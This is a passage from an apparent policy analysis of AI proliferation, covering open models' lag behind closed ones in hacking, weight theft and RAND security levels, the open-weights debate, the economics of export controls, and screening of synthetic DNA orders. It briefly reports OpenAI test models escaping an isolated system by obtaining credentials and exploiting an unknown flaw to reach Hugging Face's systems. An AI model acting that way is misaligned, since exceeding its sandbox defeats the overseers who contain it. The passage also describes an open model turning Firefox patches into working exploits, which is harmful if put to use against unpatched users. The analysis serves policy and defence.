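| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. This may be because developers aim for good scores on well-known general tests, and some train on the questions. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the testing company Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of it.

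Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in quality. If closed models have just improved quickly, an open model can match the frontier of three months ago and still be far behind today's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65.

The same article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models under the name Z.ai, has reportedly postponed releases because it can rent fewer chips in Asia, and American companies have made distillation harder. If this is right, chip restrictions also slow the spread of open weights, because a developer must train a model before releasing its weights. But the nine-month figure is a forecast based on press reports, and the November rule on rented chips is too recent for its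 effect to show in finished models.

### Using the lag as a warning

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, much like the "adaptation buffers" that Helen Toner describes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have caught up between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. K3 failed to complete a single V8 attack in July, which suggests they hadn't by then.

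Defenders have less time than the lag suggests, because a fix protects people only after they install it. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive the finished update. Epoch AI researchers gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, a newer open model. It identified what each one repaired and built a working attack on users who hadn't yet received the update. The model did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

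Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software one month after its release, the manufacturer takes two months to write a fix, and most hospitals take four more to install it. If an equally capable open model appears five months after the closed one, those hospitals are exposed for the last two of the seven months they need. Publishing the fix may also show attackers where to look. Installing the fix a month sooner would help as much as delaying the open model by a month, and would not require any foreign developer's agreement.

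### Military users

Chinese military researchers have adapted open models from the United States and China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a team including researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The team trained the model further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small dataset, and reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not cut off access to weights that had already been downloaded. The company replied that one outdated American model made little difference to a country investing so heavily in AI.

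Within days Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI announced a military version. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders increasingly named DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used a DeepSeek model. Tenders and trade shows are evidence that armed forces want these models, but not that the systems work well or that anyone has used them in combat.

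Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate over weights has focused on hypothetical biological and nuclear weapons and overlooked armies' existing use of AI for surveillance and selecting targets. They trace the problem to the personal information that companies collect from the internet or buy from data brokers and use to train general-purpose models. Some of this information can be extracted from the finished model, so an army that downloads the model or pays for access may get it too. They call this spread covert because nothing in the transaction looks like an arms sale.

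They add that methods for removing particular people's data from a trained model don't solve this, because comparing the model before and after the removal can help an attacker reconstruct the deleted records. They recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models and considering separate models for military work.

Their evidence that armies learn about individuals from general-purpose models is thin. They cite Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that selected targets in Gaza, but acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model. Several of their other examples are sales pitches. An army looking for someone would probably do better to buy records from a data broker than to query a model, whose output about individuals is patchy and sometimes made up.

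The argument is more persuasive for models that process information an army already has. Software that summarises intercepted messages or describes people in camera footage can help with targeting even if it learned nothing in training about the people being targeted, so removing personal data from the training set wouldn't prevent this use. If an army runs such a model on its own computers, the developer has no requests to review.

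### Stealing weights

Theft can eliminate the lag altogether, because the thief gets the newest model rather than an imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand:

| Security level | Should withstand | Resources RAND assumes for the attack |
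|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

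RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. A thief could copy K3's 1.4 terabytes in about three hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second it would take 13 days, long enough for someone to notice. The fifth level would require much stricter isolation and would also require equipment that didn't yet exist in 2024. RAND expected companies to need government help to reach it.

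When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced such a limit and a requirement that two people approve sensitive access. It said these protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, a goal that roughly matches RAND's third level. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a framework that recommends RAND's higher levels for more dangerous models. These are statements of intent, and outsiders have little way to check whether the companies follow them.

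An incident in July 2026 suggests that even leading developers can misjudge their own defences. OpenAI was testing several models in what it thought was an isolated system. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained passwords or similar credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who isolated the models inadequately. Nobody has alleged that weights were stolen, but a thief could use an unnoticed way out of a secure system to steal them.

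The best-known leaks came from people with permission to use the weights. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Checking who receives the weights therefore seems to matter as much as keeping hackers out. However, public cases are weak evidence about state theft, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

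Khlaaf and colleagues also mention attacks that copy parts of a model through its API. They cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This is a serious leak, but one layer is a tiny part of a model and can't run by itself, so someone who wants a complete copy still has to steal the weight file.

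### The dispute over publishing weights

Supporters of open models argue first that they allow outside scrutiny. Researchers with the weights can examine how a model produces its answers, which they can't do through an API, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Users can also keep their data on their own computers, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model they rely on. For example, the June 2026 export order would not have affected a hospital that had built its software on an open model.

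Armed forces value the same independence. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written before the recent advances in hacking, argues that open models would let the Pentagon change contractors and keep the same underlying model. The paper compares weights to the technical data needed to maintain an aircraft. The US Army once rejected a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, partly because the bidder hadn't met its requirements for an open design that other companies could service.

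Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Closed developers therefore have a commercial interest in restricting open weights, and Moonshot has one in keeping them unrestricted.

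Smaller countries gain only partial independence. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future models, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models. More suppliers would reduce the risk. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model the same week that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

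The main argument against publishing weights is that it can't be undone. As AISI notes, a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can no longer add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same criticism of GLM-5.2.

Supporters reply that one more open model adds little danger if others are already as good. OpenAI used this reasoning before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To imitate what a malicious user might do, it trained test versions to be as capable as possible in biology, and found that existing open models performed nearly as well. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, small increases in danger can add up. After ten releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, the public can have a far more dangerous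 model that no single developer feels responsible for.

Delaying the publication of model weights would preserve most of the benefits. If a developer waits six months while defenders fix the flaws its model can find, researchers and hospitals still get the weights. If it publishes too early, nobody can correct the mistake. But waiting puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage, because a six-month-old model attracts far fewer users and a competitor may publish first. A delay would therefore have to cover Chinese, American and European developers together, which no government can require by itself.

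### What someone can still check

Once a model's weights are published, no one person can protect everyone by refusing to supply them. The joint assessment of K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline, which shows that governments can test a model before its weights are public. The governments that carried out the assessment had no power over what Moonshot did next, but China's government does. Any rule on dangerous open models would therefore depend largely on China's cooperation as long as Chinese companies make the best open models. Download sites could ask users for identification, but the Llama leak shows that this achieves little once a single user reposts the files.

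Hosting services offer a better opportunity for control. Because K3 needs about 24 H100s, most of its users will probably pay a company to run it for them. That company can check identities, look for signs of attacks and close accounts, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It has less reason to do so than they have, since it didn't build the model and its customers can easily take the same weights to a competitor. Some hosts also attract customers by promising not to keep their requests. Rules for all large hosts would prevent the most careful ones from losing business to the others, but wouldn't affect someone who rents bare servers or owns the chips.

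Checks on computing power work only on large users. The November 2026 rule begins at about 758 H100s, enough to run more than 30 copies of K3 at once, and it applies to companies from certain countries rather than to criminals. A group that needs one copy for a week will stay far below any practical threshold. Officials are much more likely to notice someone who trains the next open model or runs thousands of automated attackers, because either would take a large data centre for weeks.

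## How long controls last as costs fall

Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 costs about $8,000 a week, and an equally good model will probably cost less to run next year. A control that never changes therefore holds back fewer people over time. In a RAND study published in August 2026, Sytsma models this process to find out when it overwhelms the governments trying to enforce the control.

### An economic model of proliferation

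In the model, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth having. The governments running the controls, which Sytsma calls a regime, will tolerate some of these actors, such as allies or vetted companies. They must keep the capability from the rest, and that takes money and staff. A simplified version, in notation that isn't Sytsma's, has three lines:

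an actor acquires the capability if value > cost

excess demand = actors for whom value > cost − actors the regime tolerates

the regime lasts while cost of policing excess demand ≤ enforcement budget

Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The simplified version's three conditions differ from Sytsma's. The cost must keep falling, the number of willing buyers must outgrow what the regime tolerates, and the cost of policing them must outgrow the budget. Governments can do little about the falling cost short of a worldwide ban on AI research. They have more influence over the other two conditions because they can vet and admit more buyers or find cheaper ways to watch them.

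Export controls and cloud rules make a capability more expensive to acquire. According to Sytsma, this changes the decision only for actors near the margin. If a capability costs $10 million and a control raises that to $40 million, a government that values it at $1 billion will still buy it, and a gang that values it at $1 million wouldn't have bought it anyway. The control stops only those who value it at between $10 million and $40 million, and only until the cost falls below what the capability is worth to them.

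### Calculating the delay

Suppose a control multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. The control's effect has worn off when the cost, including the extra burden, is back where it started:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from RAND. If a control makes a capability four times as expensive and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, the delay is 1.39 ÷ 1.10 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. If the cost falls by a factor of ten each year, the delay is about seven months.

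The time a control lasts grows more slowly than the cost it imposes. A control that made the capability 16 times as expensive would last only twice as long as one that made it four times as expensive.

The yearly fall in cost is hard to measure. Most researchers estimate algorithmic progress, which is how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

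The price of using a finished model seems to have fallen faster than most estimates of the fall in training costs. Epoch AI puts the median fall at fiftyfold a year for a given level of performance, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers.

| Source | What falls | Yearly fall | Delay if the cost quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Computation to train a model | 2.8-fold | 16 months |
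| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Computation to train a model | 2- to 6-fold | 9 to 24 months |
| *The Closing Window* | Computation to train a model | 3- to 60-fold | 4 to 15 months |
| Epoch AI, in Advisor Perspectives | Price of running a model | 50-fold (median) | 4 months |

The delay therefore ranges from four months to two years, depending on the estimate. The training estimates are more relevant to an actor that wants to train its own model, but they don't account for chips getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI processors has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress each year, this cuts the cost of training about 4.2-fold a year and shortens the delay from 15 months to just under 12.

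One of their examples supports the lower estimates. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low price.

Direct measurements vary so much that a precise estimate of the delay would be misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years. Yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. The paper also warns that a careless comparison could suggest an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in one year.

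Small groups may also have gained less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes, both most useful at large scale, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older design, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer, which processes many words at once. They also learned to balance a model's size against the amount of text used to train it. If the paper is right, the cost of small-scale training has fallen more slowly, and a control could delay a group with few chips for longer than the table suggests. The argument relies partly on extrapolation, and it matters less for anyone who can download a model a large developer has already trained.

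*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) claims that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. That is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, slower than most of the estimates for AI. Even at that rate, a control that quadruples the cost lasts 18 months. That may be long enough to fix a known software flaw, but not to rebuild a country's public health system.

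### Why monitoring becomes more expensive

When a capability becomes cheaper, officials have more potential buyers to watch. Suppose, in another illustration that isn't RAND's, that ten actors find a capability worth its cost and the regime tolerates eight of them. Each year, the cost falls to a third of what it was and the number of willing buyers triples. The regime has $100 million a year to spend on enforcement. It can investigate each unwanted buyer separately for $2 million, or spend $20 million a year on a shared system plus $200,000 per unwanted buyer.

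| Year | Willing buyers | Buyers to keep out | Cost of separate investigations | Cost of the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | $4 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 30 | 22 | $44 million | $24 million |
| 2 | 90 | 82 | $164 million | $36 million |
| 3 | 270 | 262 | $524 million | $72 million |
| 4 | 810 | 802 | $1.6 billion | $180 million |

Separate investigations exceed the budget after about 19 months, while the shared system stays within it for about 40. Sharing therefore adds 21 months, whereas quadrupling the cost of the capability would add 15 months to either method. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sytsma recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors.

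The example counts only buyers who should be refused. Officials also have to check honest buyers to find the hostile ones, and when hostile buyers are rare, most alerts are false. Monitoring also becomes more intrusive as costs fall. A government can find out who owns a few dozen giant data centres without intruding on the public, but monitoring everyone with a powerful computer would invade many people's privacy.

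Toner distinguishes policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. Frontier targets concern whoever has the best models, which still take enormous clusters to train. Fixed-capability targets aim to keep a particular skill, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, from anyone who might misuse it. Export controls can limit how many countries build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

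Toner also asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons needing less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner concludes that permanent nonproliferation aimed at terrorists would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Many of its advocates, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which Toner supports too.

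Falling costs also weaken limits on training compute, such as the ban above 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the requirement would drop below that threshold in about four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, that would take about 13 months. A single H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 training operations in a year, and the requirement would fall to that level in about eight years at the slower rate or just over two at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, but the faster one would leave hardly any time to negotiate a treaty before its limit needed revising.

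### Several routes, defences and a moving frontier

The delay formula uses a single cost for each capability, but an actor can usually choose the cheapest of several routes. Chip controls might quadruple the cost of training a model without delaying a group that downloads an open model instead. Open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only about four to seven months.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assigns each route to an advanced model a constant success rate and adds the rates together. Suppose an actor can steal a model, distil one or wait for a foreign release, and each route has a rate of 0.3 a year. The total is 0.9, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.9 years, or about 13 months. Closing one route reduces the total to 0.6 and raises the average wait to 20 months. The remaining routes limit how much delay any single control can add, however well officials enforce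 it.

Controls can also delay people who would use a model for defence. In Commey's main scenario, well-resourced attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Defenders take about 17 months, because a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software can't steal weights or buy access through a front company. After one year, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 per cent. Withholding a model does delay opportunists, who have no other route, and Commey accepts that it may therefore be the better policy. He chose these rates rather than measuring them, and his ranking of policies depends heavily on the ranges he allows.

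The formula also assumes that a capability's value to attackers stays constant, but better defences reduce it. If the cost of a hacking capability falls threefold a year but software repairs cut its value to attackers by a third each year, the ratio of cost to value falls only twofold a year. The 15-month delay then grows to two years. If the value fell as fast as the cost, the control would last indefinitely. This is a strong argument for combining controls with better defences, which make the same control last longer.

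A developer can help selected defenders by giving them an AI model before everyone else. In Commey's model, this works only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take six months on average and attackers find substitutes at the rate in his main scenario, a six-month head start gives defenders about a 52 per cent chance of finishing in time. Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance to 64 per cent, while instead halving the defenders' average time to three months raises it to 74 per cent. Helping a hospital install updates faster may therefore do more good than giving it the AI model earlier. Toner would also invest in forecasting dangerous capabilities, which would let defenders start before anyone has the AI model.

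In Sytsma's analysis, actors weigh costs against benefits, but terrorists sometimes misjudge them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain. A group like that may keep trying even when the cost far exceeds any sensible estimate of the benefit. Aum's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, which a capable AI model might supply at very little cost.

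Competition between states is different because the frontier keeps moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would make runs 3,000 times larger by 2030 if it continued. On that trend, a rival limited to a quarter of the leader's compute stays about ten months behind in the size of its training runs for as long as the limit holds. Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers may keep their best algorithms secret, which would increase the lead. The chip controls on China are aimed at a rival state, so falling costs are a much weaker argument against them than against controls aimed at terrorists.

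### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Sytsma advises controlling the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, such as synthetic DNA, because they may remain scarce after the models become widely available. Customers order DNA by uploading a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days.

A company that sells synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. Sequence screening software compares the order with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria and the genes for toxins, and an expert looks at any match. Customer screening is a know-your-customer (KYC) check on who is ordering, where they work and why they need the material. The company needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, whereas someone with no laboratory probably doesn't.

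These checks are fairly close to the enforcement Sytsma recommends. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that the screening software already exists, including the Common Mechanism, a baseline tool from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. Once a company has such software, checking another sequence costs little. Customer checks cost more, but IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that AI could reduce their cost to a small part of the price of an ordinary order. ChinaTalk also argues that strict American rules would do little to help Chinese biotechnology companies pull ahead, because they would slightly delay DNA orders that take days, while developing a drug takes years.

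DNA is no longer scarce in the way that enriched uranium is. For example, according to IFP, some genetic material that once cost $300,000 now costs less than $1,000. Price no longer stops many people, so protection depends on suppliers refusing suspicious customers.

Most suppliers of synthetic DNA may not screen their orders. RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. The largest companies also handle most orders, so the share of DNA sold without screening is probably much lower than the share of suppliers that don't screen. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, as A. Q. Khan's customers did. Many suppliers in poorer countries face no screening requirement, often because their governments haven't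 considered the issue rather than because they oppose it. RAND suggests treating screening as a matter of degree, which would let a small company begin with basic checks.

Richer countries have gaps too. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The policy grew out of President Biden's AI order and, as a condition on research grants, doesn't bind buyers who spend private money. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls existing American measures ill-equipped for threats involving AI and names DNA synthesis and safeguards on the models as the two critical points for control.

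An attacker could also avoid detection by splitting an order. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists fragmented orders and suppliers that don't screen among the ways around existing barriers, and adds that viruses are easier to synthesise than more complex organisms because their genomes are shorter. The 2024 American policy initially covered pieces of at least 200 genetic letters and was due to cover pieces of 50 from October 2026. A lower limit makes splitting harder, but short pieces match harmless organisms more often, which creates more work for the experts. Even with a low limit, each of several suppliers might see only a harmless-looking part. Suppliers could detect the pattern by comparing orders, much as AI companies trace connected accounts, but they would have to share confidential information about customers' research.

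AI may weaken sequence screening as well. CSIS warns that future biological design tools, models trained on genetic or protein data, could help to create pathogens that evade existing safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 per cent of such tools had any safety measures in 2025. It cites an investigation that classed 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. If a design doesn't resemble any known danger, a supplier may be able to check only the customer's identity and stated purpose. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) therefore recommends checks on metadata and audit logs before synthesis. These records might show how someone produced a design, but an attacker running an open-source tool at home could fake them.

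Someone who gets the DNA still needs equipment, trained people and tests that show whether the design works. The Belfer Center judges that these barriers still matter but are weakening. Vaccines and protective equipment would be a more lasting defence, but they take longer to provide than most controls on AI are likely to last, and much longer than a supplier needs to install screening software. IFP notes that even in the fastest vaccine campaign in history, against COVID-19, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.
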